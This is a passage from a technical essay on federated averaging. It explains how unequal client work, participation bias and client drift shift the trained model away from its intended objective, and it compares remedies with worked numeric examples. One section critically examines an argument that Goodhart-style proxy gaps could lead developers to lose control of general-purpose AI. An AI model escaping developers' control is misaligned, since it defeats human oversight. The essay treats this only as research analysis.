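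Evaluation can also have the same bias as training. Suppose both clients do equal work, but client 1's updates reach the server in only a third of rounds, while client 2's always do. If the server counts a missing update as no change, the weights are again ¼ and ¾ and the model settles at 75. If evaluation results arrive at the same rates and the server averages those it receives, the average loss is 937.5 for the model at 75 and 1,250 for the one at 50, so the displaced model scores better than the intended one.

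This could happen in real systems. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021) describes a system that evaluates models only on devices whose owners have opted in, and only while those devices are idle, plugged in and on an unmetered network. It lists these conditions as possible sources of bias. Devices must meet similar conditions to take part in training.

Kuo, Thaker and colleagues (2022), in *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning*, measured how poor evaluation affects the choice of model. They trained models with different settings, such as learning rates, and picked the best according to a sample of clients. With very small samples, the median error of the chosen model rose by up to 8% on an image dataset and up to 2% on three others. Sampling about 100 clients brought performance close to that of a full evaluation. But when they made the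 sampling favour clients on which the models already did well, the choices got worse on two of the four datasets. On those two, many settings produced models that did poorly overall but extremely well on a few clients. A larger sample from the same skewed pool would reduce the noise but would not remove the bias.

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), an account of Google's production system, offers some evidence on the other side. It acknowledges that the system's conditions for participation could bias the model. As a safeguard, Google compared finished models in tests on live users, using several app-specific metrics. The developers had not found bias to be a problem in practice, although they thought this probably depended on the application and the population. These tests are good for catching a model that is worse than the one already in use, but less useful for finding out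 whether federated training missed a better model, since nobody has that model to test.

### A general argument from imperfect training

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make an argument that would apply to FedAvg and nearly all other machine learning. They begin with what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. In their formal version, the trained model must achieve the lowest loss that any function could achieve on the population, meaning the full range of situations in which the model will be used.

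This is a very demanding standard, and they argue that real models never meet it. They use a standard split of the excess loss, which is how much worse the trained model does than the best possible function:

excess loss = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

- Approximation error arises because the chosen architecture can't represent every function. Even its best model may fall short of the best function.
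- Estimation error arises because training uses a finite sample. The best model for that sample is usually not the best one for the population.
- Optimisation error arises because training has limited compute and stops before it finds the best model for the sample.

Maier and colleagues state that none of these terms can be negative and that the assumption holds only if all three are zero. But the optimisation error can be negative, because stopping training early can produce a model that does better on new data than the one that exactly minimises the training loss. People often stop early for this reason. Failing to satisfy the training objective is therefore not always bad.

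People who hold this view then argue that the objective itself is only a proxy for what developers want, since they can't write all of it down. Even a model that minimised its loss perfectly would satisfy only that proxy.

Maier and colleagues then turn to the formal work on Goodhart's law by El-Mhamdi and others, in which the effect of optimising a proxy very hard depends on how its discrepancy from the goal is distributed. Nobody can work out that distribution for a goal that can't be written down. Developers therefore can't tell whether the discrepancy is harmless or will eventually make further optimisation harmful, and they can't predict when the harm would begin. Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, and that without one, developers are likely to lose control of such systems.

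According to their abstract, the gaps are indistinguishable from those that end in Goodhart failure "absent a mathematical characterization". Because of that condition, the argument is about what developers can know, and it doesn't establish that every gap ends in failure.

### Two problems in applying it to FedAvg

Maier and colleagues say that approximation and optimisation errors "leave the learning objective itself unchanged". FedAvg is a counterexample when clients do unequal work. If FedAvg and ordinary training use the same data and architecture, their approximation and estimation errors are the same, so the difference between x̃ and x* has to count as optimisation error. But this error arises because FedAvg replaces F with F̃.

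It also doesn't behave as they describe. They note that iterative methods can in principle reach the global minimum if resources are unlimited. In Example A, unlimited rounds take the model to 75 and leave it there. (Unlimited communication would solve the problem, but only if the designers used it to average after every local step.)

Their split can accommodate FedAvg if optimisation error is divided into two parts, a refinement that is not in their paper. Suppose training in Example A starts at 100 and has reached 90, where F is 2,050, or 800 above its minimum of 1,250. More rounds will remove 487.5 of this excess, which is the difference between F at 90 and F at 75. They won't remove the remaining 312.5, which is the difference between F at 75 and F at 50.

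This correction arguably helps the proxy-failure view. Maier and colleagues treat estimation error as a second source of misspecification, because the loss minimised on a sample is a different function from the loss on the population. They say that their reasoning about Goodhart's law also applies to the gap between those two functions. By the same logic, it should apply to the gap between F and F̃. A federated model would then be one step further from what people want, and choosing a better F would not remove that step.

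The condition about mathematical characterisation is a bigger problem. For unequal local work with small steps, the discrepancy has a formula:

F(x) − F̃(x) = (p_1 − w_1)F_1(x) + … + (p_m − w_m)F_m(x)

In Example A this comes to 25x − 1,250. Anyone who knows the clients' losses and step counts can calculate the discrepancy for every model before training starts. Quadratic losses have an exact surrogate even with large steps, and first-order formulas for drift and noise exist in many other cases. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate the difference between a reward model's scores and what people value.

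The phrase "arbitrarily different" means that no single bound on the displacement covers every possible set of clients. For any particular set, the displacement is a definite number. In the examples that Wang and colleagues and Weng and colleagues use to support this claim, the clients' minima can be anywhere. If client 2's minimum in Example A were at 1,000 instead of 100, the displacement would be 250 instead of 25.

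So the argument by Maier and colleagues fails for some groups, such as hospitals that log their step counts and all take part in every round. Unequal numbers of local steps may still lead their model to the wrong solution, but the hospitals can calculate how much weight each one's loss received in training.

### What large deployments seldom measure

The proxy-failure view is most convincing when training involves thousands or millions of phones. The numbers that determine F̃ may then be unknown, and the formula is not much use without them.

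Step counts are easy to collect, since each phone can count its own. Losses and curvatures are harder. Many systems use secure aggregation, which, as *CQSA* (2026) explains, lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but not any individual update. Curvature would be impractical to collect even without secure aggregation, because one client's curvature matrix has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters.

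However, the server can detect a displacement without knowing its causes. At the end of training, it could ask each client for a single gradient at the shared model, computed on all of that client's data, and average these gradients with the intended weights. The average is zero at x* and 23.05 at 73.05, the fixed point in Example A for a step size of 0.1. This works with secure aggregation, because each client can multiply its gradient by p_i before sending it and the server needs only the sum. If every client responds, designers can therefore find out whether there is a gap without measuring curvatures, although the check doesn't measure the distance to x*, which still depends on curvature.

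That proviso is hard to meet. In about 1.5 million training sessions on Google's system, 75% of the phones trained and uploaded an update in time. Another 22% finished training, but the server rejected their updates because they arrived too late. The late phones may well differ from the rest. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning (2019)* notes that closing a round after enough phones have reported favours phones with fast processors, good connections and small datasets. A language model trained this way could over-represent people with expensive phones.

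A large dataset can therefore raise or lower a client's influence. A phone with twice as much data as another gains weight from its extra local steps, but it also takes longer and may miss the deadline more often. If it meets the deadline half as often as the other phone, the two effects cancel under Weng and colleagues' formula. If it does so a quarter as often, it ends up with half its intended weight relative to the other phone. Without participation rates, a designer can't tell whether F̃ gives heavy users too much weight or too little.

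Wang and Ji (2023) point out in *A Lightweight Method for Tackling Unknown Participation Statistics in Federated Averaging* that when participation rates are unknown, "the exact objective being minimized is also unknown". In their method, each client tracks the average number of rounds between its contributions and multiplies its update by that number. A phone that takes part in one round in five multiplies its update by about five. The phones estimate their own rates during training, and the server never needs them. So a designer may be able to correct an objective that nobody has written out, at least for phones that take part from time to time.

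Phones that never enrol are a harder case. In *Who Trains Matters*, Morishita (2026) separates enrolment from participation, because device requirements and consent rules exclude some people before the first round. Suppose the two clients in Example A stand for equally large groups of phones, and 30% of the first group enrol but 90% of the second. If all enrolled phones do equal work and take part equally often, the second group has three times the influence and the model settles at about 75. Correcting for missed rounds doesn't change this, because the enrolled phones haven't missed any.

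Morishita suggests giving more weight to enrolled phones of under-represented types, so that the weighted group matches the population on known characteristics, such as region and device. This removes all the bias only if those characteristics account for every relevant difference between people who enrol and people who don't, which Morishita thinks is unlikely in typical applications.

*Asking the Crowd the Right Question (2026)* describes a related problem with a method that estimates clients' biases and chooses weights to cancel them. The method's guarantee holds only if a client's bias is unrelated to whether it reports, which the paper calls "an assumption about the deployment that the data cannot check". The one-gradient check has the same weakness, since phones outside the system send no gradients.

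## The view that it is a correctable error in the algorithm

An algorithm that minimised FedAvg's written objective perfectly would bring the model to x* and close the gap. If the boat-racing agent optimised its written objective perfectly, it would circle for bonuses even more efficiently. On the correctable-error view, this difference is decisive. The designers of a federated system specified F correctly, but the algorithm fails to minimise it, so the remedy is a better algorithm.

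Researchers have proposed many such algorithms, and four of them work quite differently from one another. The numbers below for Examples A and B come from hand calculations using the published update rules.

### FedNova: dividing by the number of steps

In Example A, where one client takes one local step and the other takes three, FedAvg with a step size of 0.1 settles at 73.05 instead of 50. FedNova, the method of Wang and colleagues, changes only how the server combines the updates.

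1. Each client trains as usual and sends its total movement Δ_i.
2. The server (or the client) divides Δ_i by the client's number of steps K_i, which gives the average movement per step.
3. The server averages these quotients with the intended weights p_i.
4. It multiplies the result by the average number of steps, K̄, so that a round covers about as much distance as before.

new x = x + K̄ × (p_1Δ_1/K_1 + … + p_mΔ_m/K_m)

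*Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping* (2026) still gives this rule as the correction for unequal step counts.

If the model in Example A is at 50, client 1 moves by −5 and client 2 by +13.55. FedAvg averages these and moves the model up by 4.28. FedNova first divides 13.55 by 3, which gives 4.52, and then moves the model down by 0.48. Under FedNova, the model settles at 47.5. The remaining error is drift, which arises because client 2's steps shrink from 5 to 4.5 to 4.05, so its average step is shorter than client 1's only step.

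With FedNova, smaller steps help, as they usually do in gradient descent. At a step size of 0.01, FedNova settles at 49.75 and FedAvg at 74.8. With very large steps, FedNova can do worse than FedAvg. At 0.6, it settles at 34.2 and FedAvg at 60.9, which is closer to 50. Client 2's three steps then take it only 1.56 times as far as its first step alone, so dividing by 3 overcorrects. Wang and colleagues prove that FedNova approaches a stationary point of F even if step counts and local optimisers change every round, but their proof uses a step size that shrinks as the planned number of rounds grows.

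FedNova does not help in Example B, where both clients take the same number of steps. In that case it is identical to FedAvg and settles at 71.3 instead of 90.9.

Another description of FedNova fits the correctable-error view less well. Dividing each update by K_i and then weighting it by p_i has the same effect as running FedAvg with weights proportional to p_i/K_i, which are ¾ and ¼ in Example A. So FedNova in effect gives FedAvg the wrong objective, chosen so that FedAvg's distortion turns it into roughly the right one. People do something similar when they adjust a metric after seeing how it misleads, but unlike Wang and colleagues, they rarely know the goal and the distortion well enough to calculate the adjustment.

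### SCAFFOLD: correcting every local step

If communication were unlimited, each client could use the average of all clients' gradients at every local step. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the ideal update and approximates it with stored gradients, known as control variates. Client i keeps c_i, an estimate of its own gradient, and the server keeps c, the average of these estimates.

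1. The server sends out the model and c.
2. At each local step, the client computes its gradient, subtracts c_i, adds c and moves along the result.
3. After its last step, the client replaces c_i with the average of the gradients it computed during the round. (Karimireddy and colleagues also offer a version that uses the gradient at the shared model.)
4. The client sends back its movement and the change in c_i, and the server updates the model and c.

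At x* in Example B, the clients' gradients are 90.9 and −90.9. Once c_1 and c_2 have these values, c and both corrected gradients are zero, so neither client moves, however many steps it takes.

The control variates usually start at zero, so the first round is plain FedAvg. With ten local steps of size 0.05, that round takes the model from 90.9 to 77.2. Client 1's average gradient in that round is 73.0 and client 2's is −18.2, so c becomes 27.4. In the next round, client 1 subtracts 45.6 from each gradient and client 2 adds 45.6. The model moves to 80.0 and then to 85.5, 89.2 and 90.8, whereas FedAvg would have continued down to 71.3.

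SCAFFOLD can also correct for unequal work. In Example A, its only fixed point is 50, provided each client averages over its own number of steps. However, training may not reach a correct fixed point. Wang and colleagues tested VRLSGD, a closely related method designed for equal step counts, and it diverged when the counts varied at random.

Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients*, prove that SCAFFOLD removes the bias from client differences but keeps a bias from the gradient noise of random batches. To first order, this is the same bias that FedAvg has when all clients share one loss, and it falls as the number of clients grows. A smaller part of the bias does not fall with more clients. *Characterizing Client-Independent Stationary Bias for SCAFFOLD and FedAvg in Federated Learning* (2026) compares this part in both methods and finds it in the term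 proportional to the squared step size.

### FedProx: pulling clients back

Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, designed FedProx for networks in which some devices cannot finish their work in time. Systems commonly dropped such devices. FedProx uses whatever work they have done, and it changes what each client minimises. Starting from the shared model x, client i looks for a model y that makes this sum small:

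F_i(y) + (μ/2)‖y − x‖²

The second term pulls the client back towards the shared model x, with a strength set by μ. The pull grows with distance from x, so the client's later steps add less and less. For small steps, Wang and colleagues find that the weights in the surrogate are proportional to p_i[1 − (1 − ημ)^K_i], which comes closer to p_i as μ increases.

In Example A, a pull of strength 1 moves the fixed point from 73.05 to 70.9, a pull of strength 5 moves it to 60.9, and a pull of strength 9 moves it to exactly 50. At strength 9, client 2's first step reaches the point where the pull balances the client's own gradient, so its second and third steps have no effect. The model therefore reaches the right target, but each round achieves no more than a single step would.

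Example B does not have even this solution. If both clients solve their local problems exactly, the fixed point is 84.6 with a pull of 10 and 90.2 with a pull of 100, so a stronger pull brings it closer to 90.9 without reaching it. Each round closes about 30% of the remaining distance to the fixed point with a pull of 10, but only about 5% with a pull of 100. For quadratic losses, *Faster to the Wrong Answer* (2026) includes FedProx's local problems in the class of methods whose fixed-point error it calculates. FedProx is therefore better described as limiting the error than as correcting it.

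### Richardson–Romberg: combining two step sizes

When steps are small, the displacement due to drift is roughly proportional to the step size. Mangold and colleagues use this fact to cancel it, with an extrapolation technique that dates back to 1911. They run FedAvg once with step size η and once with 2η. The second run should end up about twice as far from x*, so they estimate x* as:

2 × x̃(η) − x̃(2η)

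In Example B with two local steps, FedAvg settles at 90.52 with a step size of 0.01 and at 90.09 with 0.02, so the errors are −0.39 and −0.82. The combination 2 × 90.52 − 90.09 gives 90.95, which has an error of +0.04. Some error remains because the displacement is not exactly proportional to the step size η, and this remaining error shrinks roughly with η². *Tight Analysis of Decentralized SGD* (2026) proves a similar result for clients that exchange models with their neighbours instead of a server.

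Since the noise bias is also proportional to η, the same combination reduces it, which SCAFFOLD cannot do. A variant doubles the number of local steps instead of the step size. It cancels drift but leaves the noise bias. (The published formula for this variant needs an extra factor of (K − 1)/K. Without it, the weights on the two runs don't add up to one, and in Example B, with two and four steps of size 0.01, the answer would be 181.8.)

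Extrapolation does not correct the error from unequal work. In Example A, FedAvg settles at 74.81 with a step size of 0.01 and at 74.62 with 0.02, and combining the two results gives 75.00. The method estimates where FedAvg would settle as the step size approaches zero, which in this example is the minimum of F̃. If both runs use FedNova, the combination gives 50.00.

The theory assumes strongly convex losses, which have only one minimum. Two runs of a neural network could end near different minima, and there would then be no reason to expect their combination to be a good model. Combining runs also amplifies random variation. If the runs are independent and the variance is proportional to the step size, a combined model has about six times the variance of the run at η. Mangold and colleagues therefore average the combined models over many rounds.

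The table compares the fixed points on the two examples. Example A uses a step size of 0.1, and Example B uses ten local steps of size 0.05. Richardson–Romberg adds a second run at twice the step size.

| Method | Example A (F is lowest at 50) | Example B (F is lowest at 90.9) |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 73.05 | 71.3 |
| FedNova | 47.5 | 71.3 |
| SCAFFOLD | 50 | 90.9 |
| FedProx with a pull of 5 | 60.9 | 80.5 |
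| Richardson–Romberg | 75.2 | 82.1 |

The examples make SCAFFOLD look better than it is, because they have no noise and both clients take part in every round. A phone that returns after a long absence would have an outdated c_i.

### What the remedies achieved in experiments

In 2020 Wang and colleagues tested FedNova on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They divided the training images very unevenly among 16 clients and trained a VGG-11 network for 100 rounds, with three random seeds. In one setting every client made two passes over its data per round, which took between 16 and 408 local steps because the clients had different amounts of data. In the other, each client made between two and five passes, chosen at random every round, and took up to 1,020 steps.

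| Local training | FedAvg, two passes | FedNova, two passes | FedAvg, two to five passes | FedNova, two to five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 60.68% | 66.31% | 64.22% | 73.22% |
| With momentum | 65.26% | 73.32% | 70.44% | 77.07% |
| With FedProx's pull | 60.44% | 69.92% | 63.74% | 73.41% |
| With SCAFFOLD's correction | – | – | 74.72% | 74.72% |

These are large gains in test accuracy for a change in the averaging weights. FedNova brought no gain when combined with SCAFFOLD's correction, also known as variance reduction. This fits the algebra for Example A, where unequal step counts do not move SCAFFOLD's fixed point, so FedNova has nothing to correct.

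However, test accuracy after 100 rounds is an indirect measure of whether a model has reached the minimum of F. FedNova also trained faster in these runs, so some of the gain may be due to speed.

FedProx on its own did slightly worse than FedAvg in both settings. Li and colleagues had reported an average improvement of 22 percentage points in highly heterogeneous networks. Part of that gain may have come from using the work of slow devices, which FedAvg discarded in their comparison.

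The logistic regression experiments by Mangold and colleagues, in which SCAFFOLD corrected drift but not noise, are much smaller but separate the causes of bias better. The researchers made the clients differ by giving half of them records with shuffled labels. They used 10 or 100 local steps per round and batches of one example. Richardson–Romberg did at least as well as FedAvg throughout. It reduced the bias on the noisy data but removed only part of it when the clients differed.

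In their later paper on SCAFFOLD, they increased the number of clients from 10 to 10,000. The error stopped falling at about 1,000 clients in logistic regression but kept falling in linear regression, which has quadratic losses. Their theory predicts this difference, because quadratic losses do not produce the bias that adding clients cannot reduce.

There is good evidence that researchers can correct specific errors. The same evidence is weaker support for the claim that they can correct all of them at once, because each method assumes conditions that a real deployment may not provide, such as small steps, little noise or clients that return regularly.

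### The consistency principle

Karimireddy and colleagues designed SCAFFOLD by writing down an ideal update and then imitating it. Sun and Tao generalise this approach into a rule they call the consistency principle. Designers first name a reference operation, which is what a server with full information would do at a given point in training. They then measure the residual, the difference between what the system does and what the reference would do. The systematic residual is the average of this difference, and random variation around it counts separately.

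Suppose the reference for a round in Example B is ten steps of gradient descent on F. At 71.3, where FedAvg has stopped moving, the reference would move the model up by 18.8, so the residual is −18.8. If the reference is instead one step ten times as large, the residual is −53.8. FedAvg behaves the same way in both cases and only the reference differs, so a residual means little unless the reference is specified.

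Sun and Tao consider a correction justified if the residual it reduces appears in a proven bound on the error that matters, or if a controlled experiment shows that reducing the residual improves the target with acceptable drawbacks. They don't recommend making every residual as small as possible.

One of their experiments meets this standard. They generated 20 random problems, each with 12 clients with quadratic losses in 20 dimensions. Each client rescaled its gradient by its own curvature, which pulled the average update towards the plain mean of the clients' minima. After 100 rounds, an average of 45.36% of the initial excess loss remained. Replacing half of each client's scaling with a common scaling halved the residual at x* and left 5.85% of the excess loss. With fully common scaling, both were zero to within rounding error.

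In real training nobody can compute the residual directly, because that requires information from every client. Researchers measure something easier, such as how far the clients' final models lie from the shared one. Sun and Tao measured this distance in experiments with FedInit, a method in which clients start each round slightly away from the shared model. A coefficient β sets the size of this offset, which is away from the client's previous local model if β is positive and towards it if β is negative. The experiments used the CIFAR-10 dataset with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round.

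| β | Distance between client models and the shared model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.815 | 67.47% |
| 0 | 0.855 | 72.53% |
| 0.01 | 0.875 | 72.82% |
| 0.10 | 0.760 | 75.95% |

Changing β from 0 to 0.10 reduced the distance and raised accuracy. Changing it to −0.10 also reduced the distance, but lowered accuracy by 5.06 points. A team that could compare only 0 and −0.10, and chose the setting with the smaller distance, would have picked the less accurate model.

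Something similar happened with FedLADA, in which each client mixes its own direction with a shared one from the previous round. The less weight clients give to their own directions, the more closely they agree within a step. On the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, accuracy was 34.1% when clients used only their own directions and 41.9% when these had a weight of 0.05. With a weight of 0.01, it fell to 29.5%. Sun and Tao suggest that at that weight the clients were mostly copying an outdated direction, although the study did not measure this.

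Agreement between clients is therefore also a proxy. It stands in for the systematic residual, which stands in for performance on F or on new data. Anyone who optimises agreement without checking the target can run into Goodhart's law while trying to repair an algorithm. For example, setting the step size to zero would produce perfect agreement, but no client would learn anything. This doesn't refute the correctable-error view, but the correction needs its own test against the intended objective.

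### The same gap in ordinary training

There is also an argument from ordinary training on one machine, which doesn't follow its written loss exactly either. With infinitely small steps, gradient descent would trace a smooth downhill path called gradient flow. Real steps leave this path. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, show that gradient descent on a loss E with step size h stays closer to the smooth path of a modified loss:

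E(x) + (h/4)‖∇E(x)‖²

For example, take E = ½x² with a step size of 0.1. One step from x = 1 gives 0.9. Over the same time, gradient flow would reach 0.9048 on E and 0.9003 on the modified loss.

Whether this counts as a deviation depends on the reference. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the residual is zero when the reference is the plain gradient step, and that the extra term appears only when the reference is gradient flow. Barrett and Dherin also note that the modified loss has the same global minima as the original. In a large network, plain gradient descent may still reach a different one of these minima.

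Training with random batches is a closer parallel to FedAvg. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied training that goes through all the batches once in random order. On average, it stays close to the smooth path of this loss:

original loss + (h/4) × average of ‖gradient on one batch‖²

Individual batches can have large gradients where the overall loss is lowest, so this extra term can move the minimum, though not in models that fit every training example perfectly. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) applies the same kind of analysis to Adam and RMSProp, two widely used optimisers.

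In Example B, ordinary training misses x* by almost as much as FedAvg does. Suppose both clients' data are on one machine as two batches, and training takes one step of size 0.01 on each, in random order. Averaged over the two orders, it settles at 91.28, which is 0.38 above x*. FedAvg with two local steps of the same size settles 0.39 below x*. If the gap in FedAvg is an instance of Goodhart's law, the gap in ordinary training seems to be one too. Nearly all machine learning would then be an instance, and calling FedAvg one would tell us very little about it.

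Someone who takes the proxy-failure view can accept this conclusion, as Maier and colleagues probably would, and reply that the size and direction of a gap still matter. FedAvg and ordinary training differ in both. With two local steps, FedAvg's approximate surrogate is F minus the term that ordinary training adds, so ordinary training favours models at which the batch losses are flat, while FedAvg favours steep ones. Smith and colleagues found that deliberately adding their term to the loss can raise test accuracy when the learning rate is small, but that result gives no reason to expect a benefit from subtracting it.

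FedAvg can also end up much further from x* than ordinary training does, because drift grows with the number of local steps. At a step size of 0.05, ordinary training on the two batches misses x* by about 2, while FedAvg with ten local steps misses it by 19.6.

The argument from ordinary training covers only gaps that vanish as the step size shrinks. The modified losses approach the original as steps get smaller, but FedAvg in Example A approaches 75. The comparison therefore gives no reason to treat the gap from unequal work as normal. FedNova removes most of that gap with one division per client.

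## The view that it is a reasonable price for less communication

Charles and Konečný, who derived the exact surrogate for quadratic losses, do not treat it as a flaw. They describe client drift as "improving convergence, but to sub-optimal points". In their account, FedAvg's apparent failures come from settings that favour speed over accuracy, and a designer who can run only a few rounds may be right to choose such settings. This argument depends on local steps reducing the number of rounds needed, an effect they explain through the condition number.

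### How local steps save rounds

The condition number of a loss is its largest curvature divided by its smallest. Training by gradient descent is slow when the condition number is high, because gradient descent uses one step size in every direction and that step size has to be small enough for the steepest one. If the curvatures are 10 and 1 and the step size is 0.1, the first step reaches the minimum in the steep direction but covers only a tenth of the distance in the flat direction.

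Several local steps reduce this imbalance. At a step size of 0.05, one step closes 50% of the distance in the steep direction and 5% in the flat one, a ratio of 10. Ten steps close 99.9% and 40.1%, a ratio of about 2.5. The steep direction is nearly finished after a few steps, and the flat one catches up. In *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods*, Charles and Konečný (2020) prove that this ratio limits the surrogate's condition number. If every client's curvatures lie between a and b, and the step size is below 1/b, the surrogate's condition number is at most:

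[1 − (1 − ηb)^K] / [1 − (1 − ηa)^K]

Client drift has the same cause as the gain in speed, since client 2 in Example B loses influence because it nearly reaches its own minimum within a round. Taking more local steps therefore speeds up training but also moves the result further from the minimum of the intended objective.

To convert condition numbers into rounds, Charles and Konečný add a server step size, a factor by which the server multiplies the clients' average movement before applying it. This factor changes how fast the model approaches x̃ but not where x̃ is, because the average movement there is zero. They also bound the distance from x̃ to x*. The bound is proportional to the following score, where κ_0 is the largest curvature divided by the smallest and κ is the limit on the surrogate's condition number:

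(√κ_0 − √κ) / (√κ_0 + √κ)

The table applies their formulas to curvatures between 1 and 10 and a client step size of 0.05, assuming the best server step size.

| Local steps | Condition number, at most | Distance to x̃ left after each round, at most | Displacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 82% | 0 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 77% | 0.07 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 62% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 43% | 0.33 |
| 30 | 1.3 | 12% | 0.47 |
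| Unlimited | 1 | 0% | 0.52 |

By these figures, reducing the distance to a hundredth takes 23 rounds with one local step and six with ten. For a model with one parameter, the displacement is at most the score times the width of the interval that contains the clients' minima. In Example B, this bound is 33.4 and the actual displacement is 19.6.

### Comparing algorithms by their whole curve

Each row of the table is a point on a curve, with speed on one axis and displacement on the other. Charles and Konečný compare algorithms by these curves rather than only by whether they converge to x*. A better algorithm has a curve closer to the corner where both values are zero.

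FedProx does not improve on FedAvg by this test. In every setting they examined, its curve was part of FedAvg's, so FedAvg could match it with a different step size or number of steps. They suggest that FedProx's pull toward the global model mainly protects against bad choices of these two values.

Server momentum improves the curve by carrying over part of the server's previous update, which speeds up training without changing the surrogate. With heavy-ball momentum, the best version considered, one local step leaves about 52% of the distance after each round instead of 82%. A hundredfold reduction then takes about seven rounds, almost as few as with ten local steps and no momentum, and the model still approaches x*. In this idealised setting, a designer should add momentum before accepting any displacement.

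They also noticed that the heavy-ball curve looks symmetric but left the proof open. The symmetry follows from their formulas, because the speed score depends on κ in the same way that the displacement score depends on κ_0/κ. In these bounds, local steps split the original condition number into two factors, one that slows training and one that displaces the minimum, so reducing one increases the other.

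### When the wrong objective gives the better model

In Example B, the intended minimum is at 90.9, and FedAvg with ten local steps of size 0.05 settles at 71.3. Hand calculation gives these positions for a model that starts at 0:

| Round | Ten local steps | One local step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 64.9 | 43.1 |
| 3 | 69.4 | 56.3 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 71.2 | 72.7 |
| 6 | 71.3 | 77.7 |

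Ten local steps give the better model by the intended objective, F, up to the fourth round, and one local step gives the better model from the fifth round on. A designer who cares only about F and can run only four rounds should therefore choose ten local steps, even though that method minimises a different objective.

However, this comparison favours local steps because it has no separate server step size. Charles and Konečný warned in a 2020 paper that comparisons with a fixed server step size are unfair. If the server multiplied each movement by 3.64, one local step would reach 90.9 in the first round. With only one parameter, F has one curvature, so its condition number is already 1 and local steps cannot improve it.

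The crossing still occurs in a fairer example with a second parameter, y. Suppose both clients have the additional loss ½(y − 100)², so they have the same optimum for y, and training starts with both parameters at 0. Each method uses the largest server step size that does not overshoot in either direction. With one local step, x reaches 90.9 in the first round, but y covers only 18% of its remaining distance to 100 in each round. With ten local steps, x reaches 71.3 in the first round and stays there, while y covers 57% of its remaining distance in each round. After three rounds, F is 1,083 above its minimum with ten local steps and 1,500 above it with one. After four rounds, F is 1,058 above its minimum with ten local steps and 1,004 above it with one.

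A designer can also change settings during training, so a fast start need not displace the final model if enough rounds remain. In the one-parameter example, two rounds of ten local steps followed by two rounds of one step bring the model to 77.2, which is better than using either number of steps throughout. The 2020 paper automates a version of this by reducing the client step size whenever the loss stops falling. In tests on three datasets, this eventually did as well as the best fixed client step size.

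SCAFFOLD does even better in this example. Starting from 0, with the same ten local steps, it reaches 80.0 in two rounds. It sends about twice as much data per round, so those two rounds send about as much as four rounds of FedAvg, which reach only 70.8. The toy problem suits SCAFFOLD, but it shows that local steps don't always require minimising the wrong objective.

### The trade-off in neural networks

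The theory covers only quadratic losses, so Charles and Konečný also trained neural networks on three datasets: handwritten characters from 3,400 writers (FEMNIST), 50,000 photographs divided among 500 clients (CIFAR-100), and lines spoken by 715 Shakespeare roles. In each round, ten clients each took ten local steps. They tried client step sizes of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. With a step size of 0, a client computes all ten gradients at the shared model, so there is no drift.

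With the server step size fixed at 0.01, the CIFAR-100 runs crossed much as in Example B. A client step size of 0.01 was best at first, 0.001 later overtook it, and 0 ended about level. The gaps on the other two datasets were much smaller. They then tuned the server step size for each client step size, over nine values from 0.001 to 10. A client step size of 0 now caught up with larger ones only near the end of training, which they note can take many thousands of rounds.

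They also used data from 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with an adaptive optimiser on the server. Smaller client step sizes were better throughout training for predicting tags. Larger ones gave a lower loss throughout for predicting the next word, although the gap narrowed. A designer therefore can't assume that drift will speed up training or that it will reduce accuracy within the planned number of rounds.

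### Why drift may cost little in practice

Theories of FedAvg often measure how different clients are by how much their gradients differ. Wang, Das and colleagues (2022), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, argue that this measure makes FedAvg look worse than it is. They note that SCAFFOLD, which should be much faster in theory, performs about the same as FedAvg on many realistic datasets.

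Their alternative measure is the average drift at the optimum. All clients start at x* and train for one round, and the distance the average model moves is divided by the product of the step size and the number of steps. In Example B with ten local steps, the average drift is 27.4, although each client's gradient at x* has size 90.9. The drift can be small even when the gradients are large, because the clients' movements can cancel.

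For example, if Example B had two more clients, a steep one with its minimum at 0 and a flat one with its minimum at 100, the intended minimum would be 50. From there, the two steep clients move equally far in opposite directions, and so do the two flat ones, so FedAvg settles at exactly 50 with any number of local steps. In the original example, drift moves the model because the steep client is the one that pulls upwards.

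Wang, Das and colleagues describe a realistic situation where this cancellation happens. Clients have different inputs, but the same rule, plus random noise, determines every client's labels. People might photograph different animals and still agree on what a cat is. If the model is linear, each client's minimum differs from x* only because of noise in its small dataset, and this noise is unrelated to how steep the client's loss is. The average drift then tends to zero as the number of clients grows, however many local steps they take.

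They tested this on FEMNIST and on next-word prediction with Stack Overflow data. They first approximated x* with mini-batch training, which averages after every step, and then let clients train from that point. As the number of local steps increased, the average drift stayed close to zero, while the upper bound used in older theories rose. They also examined models from a FedAvg run on FEMNIST after 50 and 100 rounds, and found that the upper bound was about ten times as large as the bias it was meant to limit.

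This is good evidence that drift can be small when the clients are real users, but it covers only two datasets. All clients also took the same number of steps, so the results don't apply to unequal local work. Even a small drift can allow a large distance from x* if the loss is nearly flat in some direction. In the paper's theorem, the possible distance grows with the drift divided by the smallest curvature. Neural network losses are often almost flat in some directions, and they don't satisfy the theorem's assumption of strong convexity.

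### Pretraining language models with local updates

AI developers now use a relative of FedAvg to train language models across data centres linked by slow connections. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) replaced the clients' plain gradient descent with AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, and added momentum on the server, where plain averaging performed poorly.

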